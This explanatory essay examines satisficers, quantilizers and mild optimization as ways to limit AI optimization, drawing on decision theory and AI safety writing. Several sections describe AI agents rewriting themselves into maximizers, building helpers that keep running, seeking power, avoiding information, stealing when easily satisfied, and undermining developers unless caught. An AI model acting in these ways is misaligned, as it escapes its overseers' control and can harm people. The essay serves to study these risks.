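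Another solution is to quantilize over complete plans instead of single actions. For example, the agent could draw ten plans for the whole project from the trusted distribution and carry out the best. No plan would then be more than ten times as likely as before. But this limit also applies to good plans. If a person gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the project, they succeed about 0.6% of the time, and picking the best of ten plans can't raise this above 6%. To do much better at a long task, the quantilizer needs either a smaller q, which weakens the protection against harm, or a more capable person to imitate.

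Carey tested quantilizers on three games by training them to imitate the best-scoring fraction of recorded human play. Each game had a flawed score that the agent could exploit. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, though the real aim was to hop along, and a standard learning agent learned to lean and fall over. In all three games, quantilizers did better by the true measure than agents trained to maximize the flawed score. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

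The theory did not predict this pattern. Its guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how far the flawed score can underestimate true performance, and only a pinball game met this condition. Yet quantilizers did best in the hopping game. This may be partly because the trained agents only approximated the distribution they were supposed to draw from.

A SatisfIA agent can also use a trusted distribution. One criterion Dima and colleagues suggest is how far the agent is expected to depart from a default policy, perhaps one learned from people, added up over the rest of the task. The measure is logarithmic, so making an action ten times as likely on each of six days counts the same as making a single action a million times as likely. The trader's six doublings would therefore score very badly, although each looks acceptable alone. The criterion makes such plans less attractive but puts no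 firm limit on how likely they can become.

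## Does rationality require a long project to maximize something?

An agent that passes its target from step to step, like the robot that fetched apples, aims for the same expected total throughout. According to a well-known argument, competent planning requires at least that much consistency, and some people conclude that a competent planner will be a maximizer. The argument has three steps:

1. A long plan trades resources, such as money and time, across many stages and situations.
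2. An agent that makes these trades by different standards in different situations wastes resources, because it could have traded differently and ended up with more of what it wants.
3. So an agent that plans well over a long period has a single objective that holds in every situation.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) supports the second step with an example. Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange she received and got two or three for each one she traded away. If she had valued an orange at the same number of apples throughout, she would have avoided the loss.

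In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator called Robert wants to save as many lives as he can with $100 million. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives for less money. Apart from cases where an option is too large for his remaining budget, he can avoid such mistakes only by acting as if he put a consistent price on a life.

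A satisficer with a separate aspiration level for each stage of a project can easily make Robert's mistake. Suppose a manager has one deadline for the design of a building and another for its construction. The design is late, so she pays $10,000 to save two days. Construction is on schedule, so she turns down a chance to save ten days for the same price. If only the completion date matters, she has paid $5,000 a day for time she could have bought for $1,000 a day.

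Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering obstacles. Something always goes wrong in a long task, and an agent that switched to a new target each time would rarely reach the original one, so an agent that succeeds must keep returning to some target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which implies nothing about feelings. We wouldn't ordinarily say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

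Some evidence links this kind of persistence to success at long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of AI agents' persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a set of software tasks. However, better models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation does not establish that adaptability caused the higher SWE-Bench scores.

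### Fixed goals and unlimited goals

The argument gives much better support to the conclusion that a good long-range planner keeps the same goal throughout than to the conclusion that such a planner always wants more of something.

Suppose the goal is to finish a bridge that can carry 40 tonnes by the end of June. This goal can guide every trade-off between steel and labor, and the builders can return to it after every setback. Once the bridge is finished, nothing remains to be done. The goal has a consistent utility function, which is 1 if the bridge can carry the load by the deadline and 0 otherwise. Soares's argument applies equally well to a goal like this, and he notes that an AI system can be partly goal-oriented without being maximally so.

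Yudkowsky's examples start from the assumption that more is better. Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, and Alice prefers more fruit to less. If Alice had needed only five apples and an orange for a pie, she would have lost nothing she wanted by trading. Yudkowsky is clear that the argument doesn't determine what anyone should value.

A bounded goal can still lead to relentless effort if the agent maximizes its chance of success, as the system with the pink car did. It is less clear whether consistency requires an agent to maximize that chance. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of success might choose one with 91% when another plan requires the same resources and offers 95%. This is a mistake if the agent wants the highest possible chance, but if it has no preference among chances above 90%, it has lost nothing by its own standards. Someone who defends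 maximizing may reply that anyone who really wanted the bridge would prefer the 95% plan. That is a plausible claim about what wanting a bridge involves, but the trading argument does not establish it.

How much the argument can establish also depends on what we allow agents to care about. The research organization AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, points out that any history of behavior is consistent with some utility function, since the agent could value that history above all others. Its article *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveler who flies somewhere and comes home. The traveler has paid to end up where they started, but the money wasn't wasted, because they wanted the trip. To accuse an agent of waste, we have to assume that it cares about something simpler than its whole history,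 such as the fruit it ends up with. This assumption is reasonable for most construction projects.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) challenges the second step more directly. It quotes several versions of the claim that an agent either acts like an expected-utility maximizer or throws resources away, and denies that any theorem proves it. The standard theorems prove that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it maximized expected utility, but not that every agent that breaks a condition will lose something. One condition is that the agent can rank any two outcomes or judge them equally good. An agent that can't compare two careers, for example, breaks this condition, but it may be able to avoid losses by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up.

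Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments, not proofs. He thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that any rule for acting on observations either matches the choices of someone who started with some set of probabilities and updated them correctly, or is worse than a rule that does. But the theorem assumes a measure of how bad each mistake is, so it cannot show that an agent must have one.

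### Trading a satisficer down

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off. In Yudkowsky's example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They start with a mushroom slice and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then accept a free swap to onion and another to mushroom. They now have a mushroom slice again and one penny less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

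Suppose a satisficer has 20 units and considers 10 or more satisfactory. A trader offers 19 units for its 20. Since 19 is satisfactory, the satisficer may accept, and it may then accept 18 for its 19, and so on. When it has 10 units left, it refuses the trader's offer of 9. The most it can lose is its surplus of 10 units, whereas the pizza eater can lose all their money.

A capped maximizer with a cap of 10 might accept the same trades, even though its utility function is consistent. The trader takes only what neither agent values. The satisficer may not lose even that, because its rule allows these trades but doesn't require them. If it first considers keeping its 20 units, it finds that satisfactory and never looks at the trader's offer.

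The surplus matters if the agent may need it later. If the last stage of the task could use up 5 units, an agent that has accepted trades down to 10 units may finish with only 5. An agent that also judged the position each trade left it in would refuse to go below 15.

The limit on losses also depends on the aspiration level staying fixed. If the level falls by one unit after each loss, it stays 10 units below what the agent has, and the trader can take everything. If it falls by half a unit, the trader can take 19 of the 20 units.

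Chance makes things worse for an expected-utility satisficer, even if its threshold is fixed. Suppose the trader offers to swap the agent's 20 units for a coin toss that yields 20 or nothing. The expected total is 10, which meets the threshold, so the agent may accept. If it wins, it has 20 again and may accept another toss. Over three tosses, its chance of keeping anything is one in eight, and its expected total is 2.5. Each trade met the threshold when the agent made it, but the agent would have rejected the three as a package.

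The agent fails because it applies its threshold afresh after every toss and ignores the risks it has already taken. If it carried its original target forward instead, it would refuse the second toss. It gets nothing when it loses the first toss, so it must keep all 20 units when it wins to average 10. The argument for a single objective is right about this case, since the agent fails by its own standard. An agent that can rewrite itself could fix the problem by becoming a maximizer, but carrying the target of 10 from one step to the next is enough.

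### Is a satisficer secretly maximizing?

A defender of maximizing might say that satisficers are maximizers too, only with very coarse rankings. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) work out when this is true for an agent that meets its options one after another in a list. Their satisficer takes the first option that is good enough, or the last option on the list if none is.

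Rubinstein and Salant's test is to remove an unchosen option from a list and see whether the agent's choice changes. If it never changes, whatever the list, the agent acts as if it had a ranking with ties. It takes the highest-ranked option on the list, and if several are tied, it takes either the first or the last of them, depending on which group of tied options they belong to. Rubinstein and Salant also prove that no such ranking can describe an agent whose choice does change.

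A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level passes the test. It ranks options in just two groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. A buyer who inspects every car, finds none good enough and goes back for the best one also passes. The buyer ranks unsatisfactory cars from worst to best and treats all satisfactory ones as equal, as a capped maximizer would.

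"Take the first acceptable option" can count as maximizing if the ranking treats all acceptable options as tied, but that ranking gives the agent no reason to keep searching after finding one. A tenant with a limit of $1,500 takes a $1,400 flat or a $1,450 flat, whichever comes first. No ranking without ties could explain both choices. Such a ranking could explain the tenant's choices only if the order of the flats never mattered, for instance because every list had exactly one acceptable flat.

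The redescription fails if the aspiration level depends on the list. Suppose a tenant takes the first flat that costs at least $100 less than the one they saw first, or the last flat if none does. Shown flats at $1,600, $1,500 and $1,450, in that order, the tenant takes the one at $1,500. Without the $1,600 flat, which the tenant didn't take anyway, the limit drops to $1,400. Neither remaining flat meets it, so the tenant takes the last one, at $1,450.

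Another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples is an agent that stops as soon as quality declines. It chooses 5 from the list 5, 4, 9, but chooses 9 if the 4 is removed. Someone who abandons a research project at the first setback follows much the same rule. No ranking of the options alone can reproduce these choices. A ranking of whole histories can, but one can be constructed to fit any behavior.

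An observer who sees only final choices cannot easily tell whether a satisficer or a maximizer made them. Dean notes in lecture slides that a satisficer that always searches in the same order makes the same choices as some maximizer. If the order can change, satisficing is compatible with any choices, because every option might have been good enough and the agent might have taken whichever it saw first. To tell the two apart, the observer also has to watch the search, as Caplin and colleagues did in their experiment with sums.

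### The self-torturer

A maximizer needs an option that no other option beats, and some apparently ordinary preferences leave no such option. The philosopher Warren Quinn illustrated this with the puzzle of the self-torturer, which White (2015) discusses in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or earn $10,000 by turning it up one setting. He can never turn it down.

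The man cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he prefers to turn the dial and take the money. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to turn the device off. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. For every setting, there is another that he prefers, so he cannot maximize.

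Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. If the plan correctly anticipated everything that would happen, including his later preferences, it "still binds". Suppose he plans to stop at setting 300. When he gets there he has $3 million, and he should satisfice by turning down another $10,000, even though he would prefer setting 301.

One reply is that the man has a best setting, whether or not he can identify it. If each setting has a definite value to him and 1,000 is worse than 0, at least one of the thousand steps must make him worse off. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested that he could detect such differences by trying the settings many times in different orders and describing the pain. If he called one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time, this would be evidence that the next one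 hurt slightly more. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) makes the related objection that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree and not vague.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that there is a setting at which the self-torturer should stop because the next step is a bad bargain. They imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for him to accept, however much pain he is already in. But if there were such a setting, someone already in that much pain would have to refuse the same bargain even if it were offered only once.

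They also consider a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. If each cigarette is equally enjoyable, the smoker faces the same trade-off every time. They argue that standard theory then allows the smoker to smoke every cigarette or none, but not to smoke a few and quit, though that seems perfectly sensible.

The dispute is over which of two judgments to trust. One is that a single imperceptible step is well worth the money. The other is that if a thousand steps together do more harm than good, some of them must do so individually. The second judgment seems safer for pain, which has degrees even where nobody can feel the difference. It is less obvious for goods such as the quality of a book, where there may be no exact fact about how much an hour of work adds.

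### Projects without an exact finishing line

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that most projects are vague in this way. Writing a book takes many work sessions, but no particular session is necessary. On many Sunday afternoons, you would rather read another newspaper article, and reading one more would make no difference to whether you finish the book. But if you gave in every time, you would never finish it.

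Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast writing a book with buying milk on the way home when there are seven shops along the route. You can pass any of the first six shops, but if you pass all six, you have to stop at the seventh. Writing a book has no equivalent last chance, so you can fail to write it, and be irrational in failing, without having made an irrational choice at any particular moment. They call this top-down irrationality.

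On their view, a vague project requires only that you do enough over the whole period. It also permits you to work on it at a given moment even when something else would be better if you considered that moment alone. You are rational if you finish an acceptable book without sacrificing too much else, and no individual step has to meet its own aspiration level.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reject Quinn's solution because it gives the plan too much weight. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead. He has more money, feels no different and is still at an acceptable setting, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman would answer that once he abandons the plan, he should expect to continue to 1,000. They reply that a rational person would expect to stop before then because the end is so bad.

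White has a different objection to plans. A man who never made a plan, and assumed he would stop in time, could reach 1,000 without breaking any plan. He has obviously gone wrong, but Quinn's principle cannot explain how. White proposes judging the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted any of them.

White accepts that making a plan may still be good practical advice. Selten's experiment with the financial institution supports this, since the participants who drifted into more risk were those without a stated target for surviving a crisis. Even if rationality requires only that we stop somewhere acceptable, a stated limit may make us more likely to do so.

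### How good is acceptable?

Tenenbaum took the idea further in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), arguing that a rational agent must often aim for an acceptable realization of its ends because the ends themselves are indeterminate. Simon's house seller satisfices for lack of information, but more information or computing power would not help Tenenbaum's agent, because there is no optimum to find.

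Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees with much of this but thinks "good enough" is too lenient. Suppose the self-torturer considers setting 0 satisfactory and setting 20 great. Stopping at 0 then seems to be a mistake, even though no setting is best. Andreou proposes that when there is no best option, an acceptable one must fall squarely within the highest category available. A bad option is therefore acceptable if the only categories are bad and terrible, but a satisfactory one is not if the categories are satisfactory and good. When there is an option that no other beats, the agent should choose such an option.

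Andreou's test makes satisficing much more demanding, but it still allows the agent to stop. If settings 20 and 21 are both clearly great, the self-torturer may stop at either, although he prefers 21. But the agent has to know the highest category on offer. The self-torturer can find this out because Quinn lets him try different settings each week, whereas an author can't try several finished books before deciding how good this one should be. To apply the test, the author would first have to decide how long to look for something better, which is again the problem of when to stop searching.

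Andreou also doubts that an agent can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. What someone is doing now can extend beyond the present moment. For example, a person turning on the oven can already be making a cake. Similarly, someone reading one more article may also be wasting the time they need for their book, and that can be irrational even if reading the article, taken alone, is not. If Andreou is right, an agent could in principle catch the mistake in time to correct it by asking what larger activity its current step is part of.

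Their third disagreement is about waste. In Tenenbaum's example, Larry is choosing between becoming a professional footballer and staying at home with his children. He doesn't think that either life is better or that the two are exactly equally good, and a difference of $200 wouldn't settle the choice. He chooses football and spends $200 on a ball and net. Ten minutes later he changes his mind, which means buying a $200 DVD on how to be a stay-at-home dad. Tenenbaum admits that this looks foolish but doesn't consider Larry irrational. He would consider Larry irrational if repeated changes of mind left him without an acceptable amount of money.

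Larry is in much the same position as the satisficer with 20 units, who could lose the surplus but no more. Andreou thinks even a small loss is a mistake, because Larry could have had the same life at home and kept his $200. This seems right if Larry cares about the money at all. But he could avoid the loss by keeping to his first choice unless he learns something new, which does not require a scale that measures football against fatherhood.

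### Satisficing in one part of life

The philosopher David Schmidtz concedes more to the maximizer in his defense of satisficing. He sees it as a local strategy for an agent who optimizes over life as a whole. Someone might take the first decent flat because the weeks they would spend looking for a better one are worth more to their career or family.

Salant later gave this idea some mathematical support. He treated each rule for choosing from a list as a simple machine and measured the rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs. He proved that the best compromise between high utility and low complexity is a form of satisficing that depends on what the agent has already seen. So an agent that wants as much utility as possible but has to limit how much it thinks has a reason to satisfice.

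Tenenbaum and Raffman would question whether there is an overall optimum to aim for. They imagine someone who wants to write a book, visit Auntie Mary regularly in her nursing home and run a good marathon. Doing all three is better than leaving one out, but this does not determine what to do at four o'clock on a Sunday. A defender of Schmidtz could answer that people can often tell that another month of flat hunting would be a poor use of their time, even if they can't put a value on their whole life. That judgment is enough to justify stopping in many cases, though it is much less than optimizing would require.

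On Schmidtz's account, the satisficer's standards also depend on what else it could be doing. If the tenant's other projects end, the tenant gives up less by spending weeks searching, so the standard for a flat rises, just as the house seller's minimum price rises when offers become cheaper to get.

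## Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

An expected-utility satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If it can rewrite its own program, it can also change how it makes decisions. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that this makes satisficing a poor safeguard, because becoming a maximizer is often an easy way for such a satisficer to reach its target.

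His argument compares two agents that have the same utility function, U, and differ only in how they choose:

1. Whenever they choose differently, the maximizer's choice has at least as much expected utility as the satisficer's.
2. The expected value of U is therefore at least as high if the agent is a maximizer as if it is a satisficer.
3. So if the satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, it can also reach the target by becoming a maximizer and leaving the plan to the maximizer.
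4. If the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier way.

Armstrong allowed for one exception, in which other agents might penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. Opposition to what the agent does doesn't count, since a maximizer would take it into account. Simon's work suggests a second exception, because finding the best option takes computation. A satisficer that acts sooner may do better than a maximizer that is still comparing plans. The argument's first step therefore holds for an ideal maximizer but might not hold for a real one.

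A commenter raised a different objection, that an agent with several targets might ruin its chances of meeting one by maximizing another. Armstrong answered that the agent could combine the targets. If it wants 9 paperclips and 5 staples, it can score each outcome by the smaller of the two surpluses, and a maximizer of that score will meet both targets if any plan can keep the average score above zero. The commenter replied that an agent with hundreds of targets would at least find it harder to neglect something people care about.

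The fourth step is weaker than the others. Becoming a maximizer doesn't produce any paperclips. The new agent still has to carry out a plan, so the rewriting saves effort only if choosing the plan was the hard part. The threshold rule also doesn't favor easier options. If a satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, it rewrites itself only if it considers doing so before it finds another acceptable option.

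The argument therefore shows only that a satisficer's rule permits it to become a maximizer. Another commenter asked why an agent with good enough prospects wouldn't simply stay as it was. Armstrong replied that an agent content to remain a satisficer forever would never get anything done. But a satisficer's prospects are good only because it expects to carry out its plan. If it did nothing, its prospects would fall below the threshold, and it would have a reason to act.

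A satisficer that is permitted, but not required, to turn itself into a maximizer can still end up as one over a long task, because the change is hard to reverse. A maximizer won't turn back into a satisficer if that would lower expected utility at all. If a satisficer has a one in a thousand chance at each step of choosing to rewrite itself from among its acceptable options, there is a 63% chance that it will have become a maximizer after 1,000 steps.

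### The game show

The commenter BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss, she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Her expected total before the toss is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. If Sally can only remain a satisficer or become a maximizer, her own rule requires her to rewrite herself as a maximizer, because only then does her expected total meet the target.

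A smaller change, aspiration propagation, would also work. Sally goes wrong by using the same target after the toss as before it. With aspiration propagation, she would aim for 10 if she won, to balance the 8 she would have received if she had lost.

She doesn't need to rewrite herself if she chooses a whole policy before the show and keeps to it. Accepting the first prize averages 8.5 and refusing it averages 9, so she chooses to refuse. Armstrong concluded that satisficers of this kind would already behave as maximizers in many situations. He added that one with limited computing power might still rewrite itself as a precaution if it wasn't sure it could work out all the right policies in advance.

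Sally has to maximize in this game only because her target of 9 is the highest average anyone can achieve. Suppose the second prize is 12 instead of 10. A maximizer would then average 10, but Sally could meet her target by refusing the first prize just one time in three. Many policies would be acceptable, and she could choose among them by whatever rule she normally uses. An agent that plans ahead is forced to maximize only when its target is the most it can achieve. Otherwise, it can meet the target without maximizing.

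### Approving a successor

A design is reflectively consistent if it would approve a successor of its own kind, and reflectively stable if it would approve only successors of its own kind. *Reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips. That concern is stable because successors without it would make fewer paperclips, so the agent will build only successors that share it.

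An expected-utility satisficer is consistent but not stable. Suppose it approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. If it expects 0.96 from a satisficing successor and 0.99 from a maximizing one, it will approve both. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* argues that satisficers aren't even consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximizers. Sally is inconsistent if she decides one step at a time, because a successor like her would average only 8.5. If she chooses whole policies, she can approve a successor that also chooses whole policies.

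*Other-izing*, an entry on the website Arbital, describes the same weakness in an agent that replaces its current policy only with a better one. Such an agent will approve a successor of its own kind if that is an improvement, but it may find that becoming a maximizer is a greater improvement. The entry also notes that satisficers can be wasteful. If a policy has an expected utility of 0.98 and the threshold is 0.95, the agent may mix in a 3% chance of doing something worthless. The entry lists as an open problem how to find a rule that a computationally limited agent could follow and would not abandon.

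The successor could also be something other than a maximizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to a small amount, ε. Such an agent resembles a satisficer with a standard just below the best available. It values a unit of utility one step later at only γ units now, where γ is below 1. If it can rewrite itself, its expected future value after t steps may have fallen by as much as

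ε / γ^(t−1),

up to the point where it has nothing left to lose.

Suppose γ is 0.99, so that the future is worth at most 100 units, and ε is 0.1. The possible loss is about 0.3 units after 100 steps, 15 after 500, and all 100 after about 690. The possible loss grows because the agent discounts distant harm. A change that loses 15 units 500 steps from now counts as a loss of only 0.1 units today, which is within the agent's tolerance.

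Everitt and colleagues showed that a perfect maximizer loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues later found that mistaken beliefs or slightly wrong values did not cause growing losses either, provided the agent still chose the option it judged best. Losses did grow when the agent tolerated slightly inferior choices, as a satisficer does. These results describe the worst case for an agent that can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects. In that case, a tolerant agent could drift into being almost any kind of agent, including one that is bad at its task.

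### Helpers that keep running

A satisficer can also stay as it is and build a maximizer to do its work. One of Armstrong's commenters considered this the more serious problem. A helper that gathers as many resources as possible is a simple and effective way to reach many targets, but it may keep going after the satisficer's target is met. If the satisficer's only target is to have at least 9 paperclips, it has no reason to switch the helper off once the helper has made 9.

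A satisficer may also be less careful than a maximizer about which helpers it builds. Suppose finishing a job has a utility of 1 and the threshold is 0.9. A satisficer that could do the job itself with a 99% chance of success may hand it to a helper that has a 92% chance, because both options meet the threshold. A maximizer with the same utility function would do the job itself.

Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems capable of improving themselves would have strong reasons not to, because the improved systems would threaten the originals in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens people. Armstrong's comparison avoids this problem by assuming that the maximizer has exactly the satisficer's utility function. If the agent can't be sure of copying its goals correctly, the expected utility of building a successor may fall below the threshold.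 But the satisficer in the last example would accept an 8% risk of failure, and if its target doesn't include its own survival, a threat to itself matters only to the extent that it threatens the job.

Forbidding the agent to build or become a maximizer is difficult. A machine that copies itself and makes paperclips could be extremely dangerous without maximizing anything, so the ban might not cover it. *Mild optimization* adds that an agent has many small opportunities to introduce more optimization. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a particular temperature. Within the agent's reasoning, a step that picks the highest-ranked solution is as easy to write as one that picks a random good solution.

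The entry suggests counting a helper's optimization as part of the agent's own, so that building a ruthless helper would not qualify as a mild solution even if it took little effort. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. A quantilizer, which draws its actions from the better part of a trusted distribution, offers partial protection. If building a maximizer is very rare in that distribution, the quantilizer is unlikely to build one in any single choice, but the risk grows over many choices.

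### Agents with nothing to gain by changing

A capped maximizer has no reason to remove its cap. If its utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, it values both of the prizes Sally could win at 9, and its expected utility is 8.5 whichever option it takes. An uncapped maximizer would also be a poor replacement, because it would accept gambles that the capped maximizer considers terrible.

A stable design can still go to extremes. The capped maximizer keeps its goal but may pursue certainty without end, like the system that sought more certainty that it had painted a car pink. More generally, according to *Mild optimization*, an agent will use all the energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a slightly better one that uses one more unit.

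*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) defends a smoother limit. It proposes training AI systems to value w dollars at roughly

1 − e^(−0.01w).

This gives $100 a utility of 0.63 and $394 a utility of 0.98, and no amount of money quite reaches 1. An AI with this utility function would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe. The paper concedes that this looks unwise but argues that an AI that reflected on its preferences would have no reason to abandon them. The preferences satisfy the standard conditions for maximizing expected utility, so the usual money pumps don't work on the AI.

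A long series of choices also gives such an AI no reason to change. People who refuse a single favorable but risky bet may accept a hundred of them, because the gains and losses tend to average out. But with this utility function, an agent that refuses each of several independent bets will also refuse them as a package. A long task therefore doesn't push it toward ignoring risk, though it could with many other kinds of risk aversion.

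The limit affects how much the agent cares about certainty. The AI in the example would rather cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 than steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, because cooperating has an expected utility of about 0.50 and stealing has one of about 0.09. If its utility had nearly leveled off by $10, it would steal the money. Making an agent easier to satisfy can therefore make it more willing to act unethically to secure the little it wants.

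A limit on one goal also leaves any other goals unlimited. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems things they want that are easy to provide, such as a high score on a task, as long as nobody catches them undermining their developers. If a system has no other unintended wants, it has little to gain by rebelling. But suppose these wants make up 90% of its unintended motivation, and ambitions for power make up the other 10%. Once developers satisfy those wants, almost no other unintended motivation competes with the ambitions, although the fear of losing what it already has still restrains the system. It could look like a satisficer that has become a maximizer, even though its goals haven't changed.

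### A target with an upper limit

An expected-utility satisficer never rejects a plan for having too much expected utility. Armstrong drew on this in a later post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017). If a maximizer prefers one policy to another, a satisficer may make the same choice, because any policy with more expected utility than an acceptable one is also acceptable. This no longer holds if the agent has an upper limit. For example, an agent that wants its expected total to be between 4 and 6 has to reject pure maximizing if that would average more than 6.

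Armstrong's example has three possible payoffs, 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one of them, with equal probability, and the agent chooses between the other two. It wants an average of more than 4 and less than 6. If it never randomizes, it has eight possible policies:

| Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Average | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | yes |
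| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | no |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | no |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | no |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | no |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | no |

The maximizer's policy, which always takes the larger payoff, averages 8.33 and fails. The only two policies that pass are intransitive, meaning that no ranking of the three payoffs could produce their choices. The first chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. A money pump could exploit such preferences if the agent chose repeatedly, but here it chooses only once.

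The agent can avoid the circle by randomizing. It can wait to see which payoff is missing, take 5 if it is available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. It then averages 5 in every case and does not need to rewrite itself. But this works only because of these particular payoffs. If the payoffs are 0, 4 and 11, an agent that waits may have to choose between 0 and 4, and can then average at most 4. It would have reason to settle in advance how to handle that case. Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and expected it to turn into something else very quickly, though not into a maximizer of the original quantity.

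Aspiration propagation would remove this particular problem. The original target of 5 is halfway between the lowest and highest averages the agent can achieve, so the agent would also aim halfway up the new range. Its target would be 2 if the choice is between 0 and 4, 7.5 if it is between 4 and 11, and 5.5 if it is between 0 and 11, for an average of 5.

A two-sided target can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose it wants its probability for some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would settle the matter. If its probability is now 0.5, it should not watch the video. If its probability is 0.3, it might ask an unreliable witness to watch the video and describe it vaguely, hoping the description moves its probability into that range. Although the agent can't expect evidence to shift its probability in either direction on average, it can choose evidence that is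 likely to leave its probability within the range. An agent that can rewrite itself beforehand can arrange to ignore the information instead of avoiding it.

The upper limit also doesn't rule out extreme plans, because it applies only to the average. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent could mix an extreme maximizing plan with deliberate inefficiency, so the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer in this respect. A commenter suggested limiting the variance as well, but the agent could still become a maximizer of something else, such as the probability that its total falls between 4 and 6.

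### Choosing at random among acceptable outcomes

A satisficer might seek power without becoming a maximizer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple, so staying alive leaves more outcomes open than dying does.

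Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. The satisficer accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and picks at random among those it accepts. The table compares it with a maximizer for all six orders.

| Cherry | Apple | Ghost | Chance that the maximizer survives | Chance that the satisficer survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
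| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 |

The satisficer is certain to survive in two of the orders and has an even chance in the other four. Survival is therefore strictly more likely than death in one third of the orders, not the two thirds that the paper reports for every kind of agent it tabulates. Averaged over the six orders, both agents survive two thirds of the time. So does an agent that ignores the utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random, which suggests that the survival rate depends mostly on the number of outcomes on each side.

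Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for cases where one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, as the two fruits contain two copies of the single outcome of dying. Of all the ways to reassign a utility function's values among the outcomes, at least n times as many make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set than from the smaller one as do the reverse. The theorem covers maximizers, minimizers, satisficers that choose at random, and any other agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. Since an agent with more power can usually bring about more outcomes, they conclude that the agents covered by the theorem tend to seek power.

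The theorem depends on the random choice. It doesn't apply to Simon's satisficer, which takes the first acceptable outcome it finds, because that choice depends on search order as well as expected utility. If this agent considers the ghost first, it will choose to die in the four utility orderings where the ghost is worth 5 or 10, and survive in only two. A satisficer that first considered small, familiar plans might therefore tend to avoid power.

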